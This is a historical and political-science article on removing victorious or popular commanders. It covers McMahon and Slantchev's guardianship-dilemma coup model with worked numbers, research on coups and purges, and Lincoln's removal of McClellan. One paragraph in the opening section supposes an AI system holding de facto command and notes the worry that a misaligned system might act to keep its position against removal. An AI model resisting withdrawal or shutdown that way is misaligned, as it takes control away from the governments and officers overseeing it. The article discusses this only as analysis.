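# Removing successful or popular commanders during and after wars

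## What it means to remove a winning commander

Removing a winning commander means taking authority away from someone who has directed armed forces successfully in a war, or who has a reputation for doing so. Presidents, dictators and electorates have all done this. President Abraham Lincoln dismissed General George McClellan during the American Civil War, President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, and British voters turned Winston Churchill out of office in 1945. All three men gave up their posts, but other commanders have refused to, and some have overthrown the government that tried to remove them.

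Victory gives a commander the means to resist dismissal. He gains followers in the ranks and prestige at home, and a government that wants him to keep winning gives him more troops. Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) opens with Machiavelli's warning to princes that an able hired captain will pursue his own greatness and a poor one will ruin his employer by losing. The paper's figures give the worry some basis. Coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, though only about 9 per cent of all changes of leader between 1919 and 2004.

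McMahon and Slantchev put the dilemma into a formula. Let θ stand for a general's competence and m for the military resources that the ruler gives him. His chance p of beating an opponent who has resources d is

p = θm / (θm + d)

The opponent can be a foreign enemy or the ruler's own guards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy has resources of 2 and the guards have 1. A general whose θm equals 1 beats the enemy one time in three and the guards one time in two. If the ruler finds a general twice as able and gives him twice the forces, θm rises to 4, and his chances rise to two in three against the enemy and four in five against the guards. In the formula, raising θm to improve the general's chances against the enemy also improves his chances against the guards. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a dangerous enemy can still keep an army loyal, since a general who seizes power inherits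 the war. The formula also leaves out reputation and affection. It assumes that the troops will obey their general, which may be in doubt in a real dismissal.

### Terms

Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Officer at Work*, a chapter of a handbook for American officers, define command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. An officer receives command by appointment, or temporarily by succession when the previous commander is relieved or incapacitated. The authority therefore belongs to the post and passes to whoever fills it next. American rules differ on who can command. The Marine Corps allows noncommissioned officers to command some of its activities, while the Department of the Army's *AR 600-20 Army Command Policy* (2026) describes a commander as a commissioned or warrant officer and bars civilians from command, except the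 President as commander-in-chief. The history of removals needs a broader definition, in which a commander is anyone who directs armed forces in a war. This definition includes MacArthur in Korea as well as Churchill, a civilian head of government in London.

Relief of command ends an officer's assignment without necessarily ending his rank or career. Truman's order of 11 April 1951, recounted in the Miller Center's *Truman relieves MacArthur of command*, removed MacArthur from the Korean command but left him a general. At lower levels, the Army's regulation allows a senior commander to relieve a subordinate after losing confidence in his ability to command, whether because of misconduct, poor judgment, failure to complete his duties or something similar. These grounds don't require a lost battle, so winning does not protect an officer from relief. Any commander may suspend a subordinate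 temporarily, but the relief becomes final only when the first general in the officer's chain of command has approved it in writing or ordered it himself. An evaluation report then follows, according to the U.S. Army's information paper *Relief for Cause*.

Dismissal from the service is more severe than losing a command because it ends the officer's commission as well as his assignment. American law, as published on the federal government's govinfo site, allows it only by sentence of a general court-martial, in commutation of such a sentence, or, in time of war, by order of the President. Everyday English is looser, and the Miller Center uses "relieves", "dismissed" and "removed" for Truman's firing of MacArthur.

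A purge is the removal of officers to protect a ruler's power, often with punishment added. Sudduth (2020), in *Purging militaries*, assembled data on 1,007 military purges in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005, and describes autocrats who repeatedly remove strong officers to lower the risk of a coup. Scholars disagree on how harsh a removal must be to count as a purge. Some count only removals that end in prison or death, while others include plain dismissals, according to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*. Under the broader definition, a purge differs from a relief of command only in its motive, which is hard to establish from outside. In a current example, dozens of senior officers in China have lost their posts in less than three years. War on the Rocks notes that many of them owed their promotion to Xi Jinping, who had pledged on taking power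 to rid the armed forces of corruption.

A coup is an illegal seizure of government by people inside the state, usually officers. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an attempt when the military or other elites within the state apparatus act illegally and overtly to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. The definition's limits matter for removals because officers can put heavy pressure on a government without attempting a coup. Argentine officers forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, but he stayed in office. In 2008 a Thai general advised the prime minister to step down, which was legal. Powell and Thyne exclude both events, so a count of coups will understate how often armies have influenced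 a government's decisions.

Civilian control is the rule that elected or other non-military leaders decide policy and the armed forces obey them. In the absolute form stated by Kohn (1997), soldiers decide nothing that civilians have not delegated to them, expressly or by implication, from going to war to punishing a sentry who falls asleep. Truman exercised this control when he chose a limited war in Korea against MacArthur's advice to blockade and bomb China. Most research on how civilian control fails has looked at coups and insubordination, but *Erosion by Deference* (2021) shows that civilians can also give up influence themselves by relying on the military when they make policy. A famous general makes this easy, and ministers who cite his approval whenever they defend a policy will find it awkward to explain later why they are removing him.

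### Success, credit and popularity

People who call a commander too strong to dismiss may have any of three different things in mind.

Actual success is what the commander brought about. It is hard to measure because subordinates, supplies, allies and the enemy's mistakes also affect the result of a battle. Victory credit is the belief, among the public or in the army, that he brought about the success. This belief can be wrong, and it can persist after he stops winning. Popularity is attachment to the commander himself. Soldiers who love a general may hesitate to obey his replacement, and voters who love him can punish the politicians who dismissed him.

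McClellan, MacArthur and Churchill differed in their actual success, the credit they received for victory and their popularity. McClellan's soldiers were devoted to him and he received some credit for victories, but he had little actual success. MacArthur had succeeded with the landing at Inchon, received great credit for victory in the Second World War and had a large following among American voters, though the war in Korea was no longer going his way by the time he was dismissed. Churchill had led a government to victory in Europe and was both credited for it and widely popular, but he was a political leader, and the voters who removed him could admire him without voting for his party.

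Each kind of strength makes a commander hard to remove for a different reason. Actual success makes him hard to replace, because his successor may do worse. Credit for victory makes removing him more politically damaging, even if the credit is undeserved and a competent successor is waiting. If he is popular with the troops, they may not accept the decision. A government concerned only about losing a capable commander can look for another good general, but one whose commander is popular with the troops may not know whether it still controls the army until it orders his removal.

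### The four steps of a removal

Any removal, whether by a president's letter or by a general election, has to achieve four things:

- someone with the authority to do so decides it;
- the people who must carry it out obey;
- somebody else takes over the work;
- the removed commander does not return by force.

The decision must come from a person or body that others recognise as entitled to make it. In the American system this is formally simple, because the chain of command runs up to the President. In a parliamentary democracy, voters can remove the head of government by electing another party. A dictator's right to dismiss may rest on little beyond the expectation that people will comply, so the decision tests his power. Even where the legal position is clear, the person entitled to decide may delay for fear of the public or of losing the next battle.

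The Army's regulation requires all personnel to obey the legal orders of their lawful seniors, so a dispute over whether an order is legal, or over who the lawful senior is, can become a dispute over whom to follow. Formal authority alone does not settle that dispute. Swain and Pierce stress that command involves human as well as legal relationships, and they cite an American admiral, Gary Roughead, who told new captains that trust comes only through daily personal contact. On the morning after a dismissal, the successor has the legal authority, but the troops may still place much of their trust in the man who has left. A challenger also depends on obedience and can fail without it. In 1962 Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, attempted a coup, which Powell and Thyne say failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

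Armies prepare for replacement more thoroughly than for any other part of a removal, because commanders die in battle. Under the American regulation, a successor takes on his predecessor's duties and responsibility for every order in force and for the unit's property and funds. If a commander is missing, the next senior eligible person present steps in. If a unit has lost all its officers, a sergeant or even a private commands until a new officer arrives. A temporary commander may not change the standing orders except in urgent cases. These rules are meant to keep command continuous in battle, but they also help a government that wants to dismiss a commander. When Truman removed MacArthur, General Matthew Ridgway took over, and the war went on under a commander who already knew how such a force worked. Succession rules ensure that someone is in charge, but they cannot guarantee that the successor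 is as talented.

It takes longest to confirm that a removed commander will not return by force. In Uganda, President Milton Obote grew afraid of General Idi Amin and demoted him to limit his influence. McMahon and Slantchev use the episode to show why rulers fear capable generals. The demotion reduced Amin's position but did not cut him off from the soldiers who would follow him, and he overthrew Obote in 1971. MacArthur, by contrast, came home to a parade in New York and a standing ovation in Congress, and he was free to attack Truman's policy in public. A return to politics through speeches or elections does not undo a removal in the sense used here, even if it badly damages the government.

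A removal can fail at any of these four steps, even if the earlier ones succeeded, so the historical sections follow all four.

The four steps can also be used to ask whether a government could remove a commander that is not a person. Armies already use artificial intelligence in decision-support systems, which propose targets, plans or assessments for a human to approve. Under a rule like the American Army's, no such system can be a commander, but a government could change the rule and order its forces to obey a system's instructions. A system could also come to hold command authority in practice, without any change of law, if officers approved its proposals so routinely that no human was really deciding any more. If the public and the army then believed the system had won a war, a minister who wanted to withdraw it would have to persuade them to fight the next one without it, and would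 need officers who could still do the work themselves. People who study AI risk also worry that the system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and might act to keep its position. An AI system has no old comrades in the ranks and no career to protect, so it may lack some of what made generals dangerous. Whether a government could take the authority back depends on which of the four steps rely on the commander being human.

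## Why the danger from a strong commander can rise when the war is won

The Florentine political writer Niccolò Machiavelli believed that victory itself turned a ruler against his commander. In *Whether a people or a prince is the more ungrateful*, a chapter of his *Discourses* (Standard Ebooks), he writes that a commander who conquers new territory wins glory for himself and riches for his men. This raises his reputation among his soldiers, the enemy and the prince's own subjects. The prince cannot be wholly pleased by this, and an arrogant remark from the commander is sure to inflame his suspicion. The prince then thinks only of his own safety and plans to kill the commander, or at least to destroy his reputation by telling people that the victory came from luck, the enemy's cowardice or the skill of other commanders.

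In both of Machiavelli's examples, the ruler separated a victorious commander from his soldiers before doing anything else to him. Antonius Primus defeated two armies and occupied Rome on behalf of Vespasian, whose troops had proclaimed him emperor while he was in Judaea. Vespasian's envoy Mutianus immediately took away Antonius's army, then gradually removed his authority in Rome. Antonius went to Vespasian, was received coldly and, by Machiavelli's account, killed himself in despair. Gonsalvo of Cordova conquered Naples for Ferdinand of Aragon. Ferdinand then came to Naples in person, took the army from him, then the fortresses, and finally took him back to Spain, where he died in disgrace.

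Republics do the same, though Machiavelli thinks less often. The Romans grew suspicious of Scipio, the conqueror of Hannibal, because he was young, had won quickly and had beaten a formidable enemy. The elder Cato said that no city was free if its magistrates feared one of its citizens, and Machiavelli excuses the Romans for agreeing. He argues that fear of punishment keeps successful men from becoming too ambitious in a healthy republic, but that suspicion in a corrupt one can bring on the tyranny people feared, as when Caesar took by force what ingratitude had denied him.

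In the next chapter, Standard Ebooks' *How princes and commonwealths may avoid the vice of ingratitude*, Machiavelli advises the captain either to give up his command immediately after the victory and put himself in the prince's hands, or to rebel in earnest. Rebelling would mean winning over the soldiers and citizens, making allies of neighbouring rulers, putting his own men into the fortresses, and bribing or getting rid of the chief officers. Machiavelli expects him neither to submit nor to rebel fully, because men don't know how to be wholly good or wholly bad, and the prince will crush him while he hesitates. A prince can avoid the problem by leading his army himself, so that the glory is his own. A republic has to send one of its citizens, and Rome limited the danger by having so many successful soldiers that they checked one another.

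In these chapters the captain has already beaten the enemy, so if he rebels he faces only his prince, whereas a captain who rebels during a war faces the enemy as well. McMahon and Slantchev build their model of the guardianship dilemma around this difference.

### The general's choice

The model has two players, a ruler (she) and a general (he), and five quantities that matter to his decision:

- θ is the general's competence, on a scale where the ruler's own competence is 1;
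- m is the size of the forces she gives him;
- b is what he gets from the existing order, on a scale from 0 (he is dead or in prison) to 1 (he rules the country himself);
- c is what a coup attempt costs him, whether or not it succeeds;
- T is the strength of the outside threat, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion at home.

The ruler first chooses a general and gives him his forces. The general then decides whether to stay loyal or attempt a coup. After that the threat arrives, and whoever is in charge has to face it. A general who loses to the threat ends up with nothing, even if he has just made himself ruler.

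The model sets the strength of the ruler's guards at 1. By the formula for the guardianship dilemma, his chance of winning a coup is then θm/(θm + 1), and his chance of beating the outside threat is θm/(θm + T). If he stays loyal, he keeps b provided that he beats the threat, so loyalty is worth

b × θm/(θm + T)

If he rebels, he has to beat the guards and then the threat to enjoy the full prize of 1, and he pays c in any event. A coup is therefore worth

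θm/(θm + 1) × θm/(θm + T) − c

He stays loyal if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging the inequality gives a threshold for the threat. The general is loyal if T is at least

T* = (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)]

A bigger threat from the enemy makes the commander more loyal. He would enjoy neither what he has now nor what he could seize if the enemy won, so the threat reduces the value of both in the same proportion. The cost of a coup stays the same. When the enemy is strong enough, the extra he could gain by ruling is no longer worth that cost. McMahon and Slantchev call this "circling the wagons".

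The bracketed part of the formula compares the general's chance of winning a coup with b + c. If b + c is greater, T* is negative and he is loyal whatever the threat. He is loyal only while the enemy is dangerous enough if his chance of winning exceeds b + c. T* also rises with θm, so it takes a more dangerous enemy to keep a stronger general loyal.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Take a general with θ = 1 and m = 2, who gets b = 0.5 from the existing order and would pay c = 0.1 for a coup. His chance of beating the guards is two in three, and

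T* = (2/0.1) × [0.667 − 0.6] = 1.33

Suppose the war is still going on and T = 4. The commander has one chance in three of beating the enemy. Loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.167 to him and a coup is worth 0.667 × 0.333 − 0.1 = 0.122, so he stays loyal. Then the enemy collapses and T falls to 0.1. He now has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving the remaining threat. The value of loyalty rises to 0.476, but the value of a coup rises more, to 0.535, so he rebels. His ability, his army, his rewards and the guards are the same as before.

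McMahon and Slantchev do not use the formula this way. They assume that T is at least 1 and that the general is more competent than the ruler, because a ruler hires a general when she faces a serious threat and needs someone better than herself to meet it. That is reasonable for a ruler who is deciding whether to hire, but one who has just won a war already has a general with an army. The example does not depend on an extremely small threat, since the coup is still worth slightly more than loyalty at T = 1 (0.344 against 0.333).

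The table shows what happens to the same general when one of the quantities changes.

| Change | T* | Loyalty and coup at T = 4 | Loyalty and coup at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0.5, c = 0.1, m = 2) | 1.33 | 0.167 and 0.122 | 0.476 and 0.535 |
| Coup costs more (c = 0.2) | below 0 | 0.167 and 0.022 | 0.476 and 0.435 |
| Smaller army (m = 1) | below 0 | 0.100 and 0.000 | 0.455 and 0.355 |
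| Milder loss of position (b = 0.4) | 3.33 | 0.133 and 0.122 | 0.381 and 0.535 |
| Loss of everything (b = 0) | 11.33 | 0.000 and 0.122 | 0.000 and 0.535 |

The second and third rows show two remedies for the ruler. Doubling the cost of a coup, c, makes the general loyal at any threat. McMahon and Slantchev use c to represent some of the measures that political scientists call coup-proofing, which make a coup harder to carry out, such as scattering the units or letting them communicate only through the centre. Halving the general's army also makes him loyal at any threat, but during the war it lowers his chance of beating the enemy from one in three to one in five. After the war this hardly matters, because even half the army would beat a threat of 0.1 nine times in ten. The ruler can also reward the general. If b rises from 0.5 to 0.57, the general is loyal at every threat, because his present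 position and the cost of a coup together outweigh his chance of winning one.

The model has no separate symbol for the credit a general gets for victory. A lower c could represent it, because a general whom the public admires may have less to fear if he takes power. If c fell from 0.1 to 0.05, T* would rise to 4.67, and he would rebel even with the enemy at full strength. In these terms, Machiavelli's prince is trying to raise c again when he tells everyone that luck won the battle.

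### Dismissal as a loss of position

McMahon and Slantchev do not apply their model to dismissals, but it can be extended to them. Suppose the general learns, while he still commands his forces, that the ruler is going to dismiss him. His army is unchanged, but b, the value to him of staying loyal, has fallen. The last two rows of the table cover this case. If he expects prison or execution, b drops to 0 and T* rises to 11.33, so even the wartime enemy of strength 4 no longer restrains him. If he expects a pension, his rank and an honourable retirement, b might fall only to 0.4. T* is then 3.33, just below the enemy's strength of 4, so he accepts his dismissal during the war.

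The same gentle dismissal fails after the war, when T is 0.1 and a coup is worth 0.535 to the general, compared with 0.381 for submitting. To dismiss him safely then, the ruler also has to reduce his forces. If she leaves him 0.4 (b = 0.4), she needs to cut his army roughly in half, from 2 to about 1. If she leaves him nothing (b = 0), she needs to cut it to about 0.18, an eleventh of its original size. A harsh ruler must therefore disarm her general almost completely before he finds out what she intends, while a generous one can move more slowly. This assumes that he believes her promise of a pension, and real commanders have often had reason to doubt such promises.

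If the troops accept a commander's dismissal at once, he has no forces with which to rebel. The danger lasts from the time he expects to lose his post until his soldiers stop following him. Ferdinand kept this period short by going to Naples himself and taking control of the army before removing his commander. An established chain of command has the same effect when the troops respect it, because they then obey whoever holds the post.

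### What the ruler knows

McMahon and Slantchev conclude, surprisingly, that a ruler who knows the size of the threat never suffers a coup. She can work out T* as well as the general can. She would rather have no general than one who is certain to rebel, since a rebellion would force her to survive the coup and then face the enemy. She therefore hires the most competent general she can find, preferably from a group that benefits from the existing order, and gives him no more forces than will keep him loyal. If those forces are too few for the enemy, she accepts a greater risk of losing the war. They cite Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who faced only moderate threats and deliberately kept his army weak. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, could relax his controls on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran because it was fighting for the survival of the state.

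According to this argument, an army becomes dangerous when its strength doesn't match the enemy's, not simply because either of them is strong. The mismatch arises when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, which is often the case because armies specialise in assessing enemies.

The values McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs show how damaging such a mistake can be. Their general is sixteen times as competent as the ruler, b is 0.25, c is 0.3, and the threat has a strength of either 1 or 4. If the ruler knows that the threat is 4, she chooses m so that θm = 4. The general then has an even chance against the enemy, and he is loyal because the threat is above his T* of 3.33. If she knows that the threat is 1, she would like θm to be 3 but can go no higher than about 2.2 without making him rebel.

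Suppose the ruler prepares for a threat of 4 and the real threat is 1. The general knows this and rebels, because the threat is below 3.33. He beats the guards four times in five, and if he loses, she still has to face the enemy without him. Her overall chance of survival is about 4 per cent. If she prepares for 1 and the threat is 4, the general stays loyal, but his chance of beating the enemy is only about 35 per cent, when it could have been 50. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who is unsure chooses between these risks according to how likely she thinks a small threat is. Above a certain probability she provides a small army to avoid a rebellion, and below it she provides a larger one and accepts that the general will rebel if the enemy turns out to be weak.

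At the end of a war, a ruler can be in the first of these positions without having made a mistake. She correctly gave her general enough to face an enemy of strength 4, and his success has reduced the enemy's strength to 1. The game in McMahon and Slantchev's article can't show this, because it has only one round and ends once someone has faced the threat. They write in their conclusion that the sudden end of a threat that had kept the army loyal "could put the regime in grave danger", and they leave the question to a future model with several rounds.

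Such a model would have to specify how quickly the ruler can take forces back. In the existing model, she sets m before the general decides, so he cannot act while she is reducing it. After a real victory he can, and if he expects demobilisation, he may prefer to act while the army is still together. Even if she knew exactly how weak the enemy was, she could be too slow in taking the forces back. But the general would also need time to organise a conspiracy, and his soldiers may want to go home.

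McMahon and Slantchev also suggest that rulers might prefer to keep a conflict going if peace would free the army to turn on them. In *Protecting the State*, McMahon (2015) develops this idea by letting the ruler provoke the enemy to increase the threat. A ruler who knows the size of the threat gains nothing from this, because limiting the army's resources is a better way to keep it loyal. A ruler who is uncertain may provoke the enemy to make sure the threat is large enough to keep the general loyal. McMahon tested the argument on pairs of states with a history of disputes between 1950 and 2001. States that had recently had coups were less likely to enter another dispute after a costly or decisive one, which he attributes to what they had learned about the enemy from the fighting. Exhaustion from war could also explain this, so he looked at cases where the opponent had recently fought a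 costly conflict with someone else. Coup-prone governments were less likely to start disputes with those opponents too, although they had not done the fighting themselves. The results fit his account of uncertainty, but he measured whether disputes recurred, not how many victorious armies turned on their governments.

The model treats all military resources as equally useful against the enemy and against the ruler, but McMahon and Slantchev concede that submarines and fighter jets may be of little use in a coup. An admiral who has won a war at sea may therefore be much less dangerous to the ruler than his θm indicates. They also acknowledge that a very large army may be harder to lead into a coup, because the plotters have to win over or neutralise so many units. They suggest this may be one reason the armies of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea stayed out of politics, though they expect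 such cases to be rare.

### Rival explanations

Other theories trace the danger to promises that rulers cannot credibly make or to the general's ability, and McMahon and Slantchev criticise three of them. Besley and Robinson (2010) argue that when social groups fight over public spending, a ruler cannot credibly promise soldiers enough pay to keep a full-sized army loyal, so she keeps a smaller one. McMahon and Slantchev object that coups never happen in that model, but the same is true of their own until they add uncertainty. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) consider an army that has repressed people for a dictatorship. A new democracy would no longer need this army and cannot credibly promise to keep paying it well, so the army prevents the transition. McMahon and Slantchev reply that nobody can disband an army overnight, and that fear of a coup should make the government keep paying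 it well. The same dispute could arise over an army that has won a war, since its government no longer needs it either. Egorov and Sonin (2011) argue that rulers choose less able subordinates because clever ones are more likely to notice when the enemy is weak and betrayal is safe. McMahon and Slantchev answer that an incompetent general also loses battles and wastes resources, so a ruler does better to keep an able general and limit his forces. They cite Saddam Hussein's high command, most of whose members kept their posts or were promoted after 1988.

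In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) adds a second way for the army to be disloyal. It can refuse to defend the ruler against an uprising or rebellion and let someone else overthrow him. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little need to save the old one. A large threat then guarantees loyalty only if it would destroy the officers along with the ruler, as a radical revolutionary movement might. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, the general no longer loses b when the enemy wins, so he has much less reason to stay loyal. The objection is strongest in civil wars and revolutions, since a foreign conqueror may be less willing to leave a defeated general in his post.

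### Coups during and after wars

Cross-country studies support the claim that wars between states protect governments from their own armies. In *External threats and political survival*, Arbatli and Arbatli (2016) examined disputes between states from 1960 to 2000. They found that a country in a militarised confrontation with another state was about 60 per cent less likely to experience a coup attempt in the following year. For example, if five countries in a hundred would otherwise have had an attempt, two would have had one. The association was mainly with militarised involvement in disputes. It remained when each country was compared only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries do not explain it. However, leaders may enter confrontations when they already feel secure at home, which could also produce this association.

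In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) used event history models, which estimate how the risk of an event changes over time with circumstances. They found that the risk of a coup declined during long interstate conflicts, and found no evidence that war increased it.

In a correction to their article, McMahon and Slantchev summarise the different reasons the two pairs of researchers give for these results. Talmadge and Piplani argue that an army at war has fewer opportunities for a coup and that plotters are less certain who will join them. Arbatli and Arbatli argue that a crisis lets the ruler make credible promises of resources to the army and rallies people behind the government. McMahon and Slantchev believe that their own model can account for both results. In it, the ruler and the general learn more about how serious the threat is the longer a war lasts,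 whereas their estimates diverge during a long peace. All three explanations imply fewer coups in wartime, so the figures are not evidence for one over the others, but they have different implications for the end of a war. If a coup was hard because the troops were at the front, the danger would return when they came home, whereas if disagreement about the enemy causes coups, a clear victory might be followed by a fairly safe period, with the risk growing as peace went on.

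Civil wars do not fit this pattern. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, reports that nearly one in four coup attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war, and describes earlier research as showing that the risk of coups is higher during such wars. McMahon and Slantchev count rebellions among the threats in their model, so on their account a serious civil war ought to make an army more loyal, at least when everyone knows how large the threat is. They mention Mali, where soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012 and then still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting. Their point is that the enemy outlasted the government, but the officers must have known it would and staged the coup anyway.

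The years after a war have received less attention. Sudduth notes that leaders are also vulnerable to coups immediately after a civil war, and cites a 2020 article by Peter White on peace agreements. These findings are the closest to the problem of the victorious general, but a civil war that ends in an agreement often leaves both sides armed, and the government may have made concessions to the rebels that its own officers resent.

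In *Crises and Crisis Generations*, White (2016) used data on military officers in national governing bodies around the world from 1964 to 2008. He found that officers withdrew from government in two waves after a major international crisis. The first came soon afterwards, as the army concentrated on defence. The second came years or decades later, when officers who had been junior during the crisis reached the top. China's army, for example, became more professional after the Korean War and left the governing bodies on a large scale in the 1980s, when veterans of that war were its generals. Officers withdrew faster after defeats and stalemates than after other outcomes. White argues that a crisis exposes an army's weaknesses and strengthens the officers who want it to stick to fighting. A victorious army may feel less pressure to do so, though that is an inference from his results. He also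 counted only officers in government posts, and a general can be a danger to his government without holding one.

None of these studies compares the risk of a coup after victory in an interstate war with the risk after defeat. The comparison would be difficult because the states that win are not a random selection. Talmadge and a co-author argue in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* that relations between governments and their armies help to explain who wins. If governments that trust their generals win more wars, victors may have fewer coups than losers even if victory makes a general more dangerous. A better test would follow the same governments from the last years of a war into the first years of peace and record how quickly they reduced the victorious commander's forces.

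## The order to dismiss McClellan and why the army obeyed it

On 5 November 1862, President Lincoln ordered Major General George McClellan to give up command of the Army of the Potomac, the main Union army in Virginia, while it was advancing against Robert E. Lee's Confederate army. Officers talked of mutiny and some soldiers offered to follow McClellan to Washington, but he handed over command the night he received the order, and five weeks later the army fought a major battle under his successor. McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that this was a relatively safe time to dismiss a general because the enemy was dangerous. Even so, McClellan stayed among his devoted soldiers for more than three days after learning of his dismissal.

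### The president's power over officers

The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, so he decides which general leads which army. He also controls the commission that makes a man an officer. Chief Justice Campbell, in a later judgment on this power, quoted a commission that was to last "during the pleasure of the President for the time being". The president can therefore relieve a general of his command or dismiss him from the service.

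Lincoln's powers were unusually wide in 1862. In *Blake v. United States* (1880, FindLaw), an army chaplain's suit for back pay, the Supreme Court reviewed the history of the president's power to dismiss officers. Justice Harlan wrote that no court or department of government had questioned that power between the founding of the republic and the Civil War. In April 1862 Congress also allowed the president to ignore seniority when choosing a commander from officers of the same grade in the same field, so he did not have to give an army to the next most senior officer.

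On 17 July Congress passed *An Act to define the Pay and Emoluments of certain Officers*, which deals mostly with matters such as forage, chaplains and regimental bands. Section 17 "authorized and requested" the president to dismiss any officer whom he judged unsuitable, or whose departure would promote the public service. Attorney General Devens later observed that the president already had this authority and that the section's force probably lay in the word "requested", which showed that Congress wanted Lincoln to use his power.

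Congress changed its mind after the war. In 1866, as a conflict with President Andrew Johnson over the defeated South approached, it repealed section 17 and the rule on seniority, and stopped the president from dismissing officers in peacetime without a court-martial. The next year it forbade him to remove the general of the army without the Senate's approval. According to Harlan, Congress did this because most senior officers had the confidence of the party that controlled it. A legislature can therefore make a commander harder to remove when it trusts him more than it trusts the president.

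The Court held that the president and Senate could still displace an officer by appointing someone else to his post, as they had done to the chaplain. It did not say whether Congress could restrict that power too. How far Congress can protect officials is still debated. CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, argues that Congress can set standards for military promotions despite *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court allowed the president to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

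Presidents use these powers unevenly. In *American Civil–Military Relations and Presidential Power of Removal*, Snyder (2023) compiled a dataset of all senior American defence officials, civilian and military, from 1947 to 2021 and tested whether removals depended on the president's expected support in Congress, on party, and on officers' institutional protections. Presidents were more likely to remove officials whom they or a president of their own party had appointed. Snyder found little evidence that they waited until the Senate was likely to approve a replacement. George W. Bush, for example, replaced Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld after the Republicans had lost both houses of Congress in November 2006, even though a new nominee could then expect a harder hearing.

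Civilian and military officials lost their posts at similar rates, but Snyder's results suggest that officers had some protection from the harsher forms of removal. In 2007, for example, Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, chose not to renew General Peter Pace's term as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to avoid a contentious Senate confirmation. Snyder thinks this protection keeps the army out of party politics but weakens the threat of dismissal, on which civilian control partly depends. His data cannot show how often a president wanted to remove a general but held back. The protection may have weakened since 2021. Axios' *The other regime change* (2026) counted 13 military officials who had been removed or had retired under the second Trump administration by early April 2026, while the country was fighting in the Middle East. Because the count includes retirements, it overstates the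 number of dismissals.

### McClellan's hold on the army

McClellan took command of the troops around Washington in the summer of 1861, after their defeat at Bull Run, and made an organised army out of raw recruits. Private Robert Tilney, whose memoir HistoryNet quotes, remembered that the men idolised him, partly for this work and partly for something in his manner. McClellan wrote that summer, in a letter published by the history website Mr. Lincoln and New York, that one small success might let him become dictator, but that he would decline. By July 1862 he believed his soldiers' affection protected him from his own government. *Slow & steady wins the race*, on the same website, quotes his letter to Samuel Barlow, a political ally, in which he claimed that only "the fear of the effect upon my men", and perhaps public opinion, had prevented his removal.

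Lincoln had already reduced McClellan's authority once. On 11 March 1862 he removed him as general-in-chief, a post McClellan had held since November, and left him in command of the Army of the Potomac. McClellan's staff learned of it from the newspapers. The news caused dismay at headquarters but no resistance, and McClellan had lost only his authority over distant armies that hardly knew him.

The second reduction took away McClellan's own soldiers. After his campaign against Richmond, the Confederate capital, failed in early summer, the government withdrew his army from the peninsula east of the city and transferred much of it to General John Pope. McClellan wrote to his wife on 10 August that "the dolts in Washington" were bent on destroying him, and that if his "coup" succeeded his enemies would be at his feet. HistoryNet presumes he meant a political success, since he kept sending the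 troops as ordered. Pope lost the Second Battle of Bull Run at the end of August, and the Union lost nearly 17,000 men in the campaign. In early September Lincoln gave McClellan command again, against the wishes of several cabinet members, because the beaten troops trusted him and no other general seemed able to restore order so quickly.

Lee then invaded Maryland. At Antietam on 17 September, McClellan had about 54,000 men in action against Lee's 31,000. McClellan lost about 12,400 men and Lee about 10,300, and Lee retreated to Virginia. McClellan waited more than five weeks before following in force.

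McClellan's conduct led Lincoln to suspect that some officers did not want to destroy Lee's army. Major John Key, a staff officer in Washington whose brother served on McClellan's staff, had reportedly told a fellow officer that the army had let Lee escape on purpose, to exhaust both sides until they agreed on a compromise that preserved slavery. Lincoln questioned Key and the other officer in late September and dismissed Key from the service. R Street Institute's *Civilian Control Is A Fundamental Part of Our Norms and Constitution* describes Key's offence as public criticism of Lincoln's war strategy, but he had made the remark in conversation. In a letter to Key that November, Lincoln said he had wanted to make an example of him because he feared that other officers were also holding back on purpose. McClellan would later lose his command but not his commission.

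Lincoln visited the army in early October, and the two men understood the visit differently. In letters to his wife, printed in the memoir *McClellan's Own Story* on the Antietam Institute website, McClellan guessed that Lincoln had come to "push me into a premature advance", then reported happily that the President had called him the best general in the country. According to Segal (2013), Lincoln candidly criticised his tactics and told him to advance within two weeks. On 13 October Lincoln wrote to ask whether McClellan was being over-cautious in assuming that his army could not do what Lee's was constantly doing. McClellan replied to such pressure with requests for supplies, especially horses. On 25 October Lincoln read a dispatch about sick and tired cavalry horses and asked what they had done since Antietam "that fatigues anything". McClellan told his wife that he couldn't get used to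 such jibes when he had not deserved them.

The complaint about supplies had some basis. *Little Mac's Big Fall*, an article by the historian George Rable in Civil War Monitor, describes railway delays and bottlenecks once supplies reached the army. The Quartermaster General, Montgomery Meigs, insisted that his department had met every requisition promptly, but admitted that another 13,000 horses were hard to find. McClellan's own chief quartermaster remarked that an army would never move if it waited for every commander to report that he needed nothing more.

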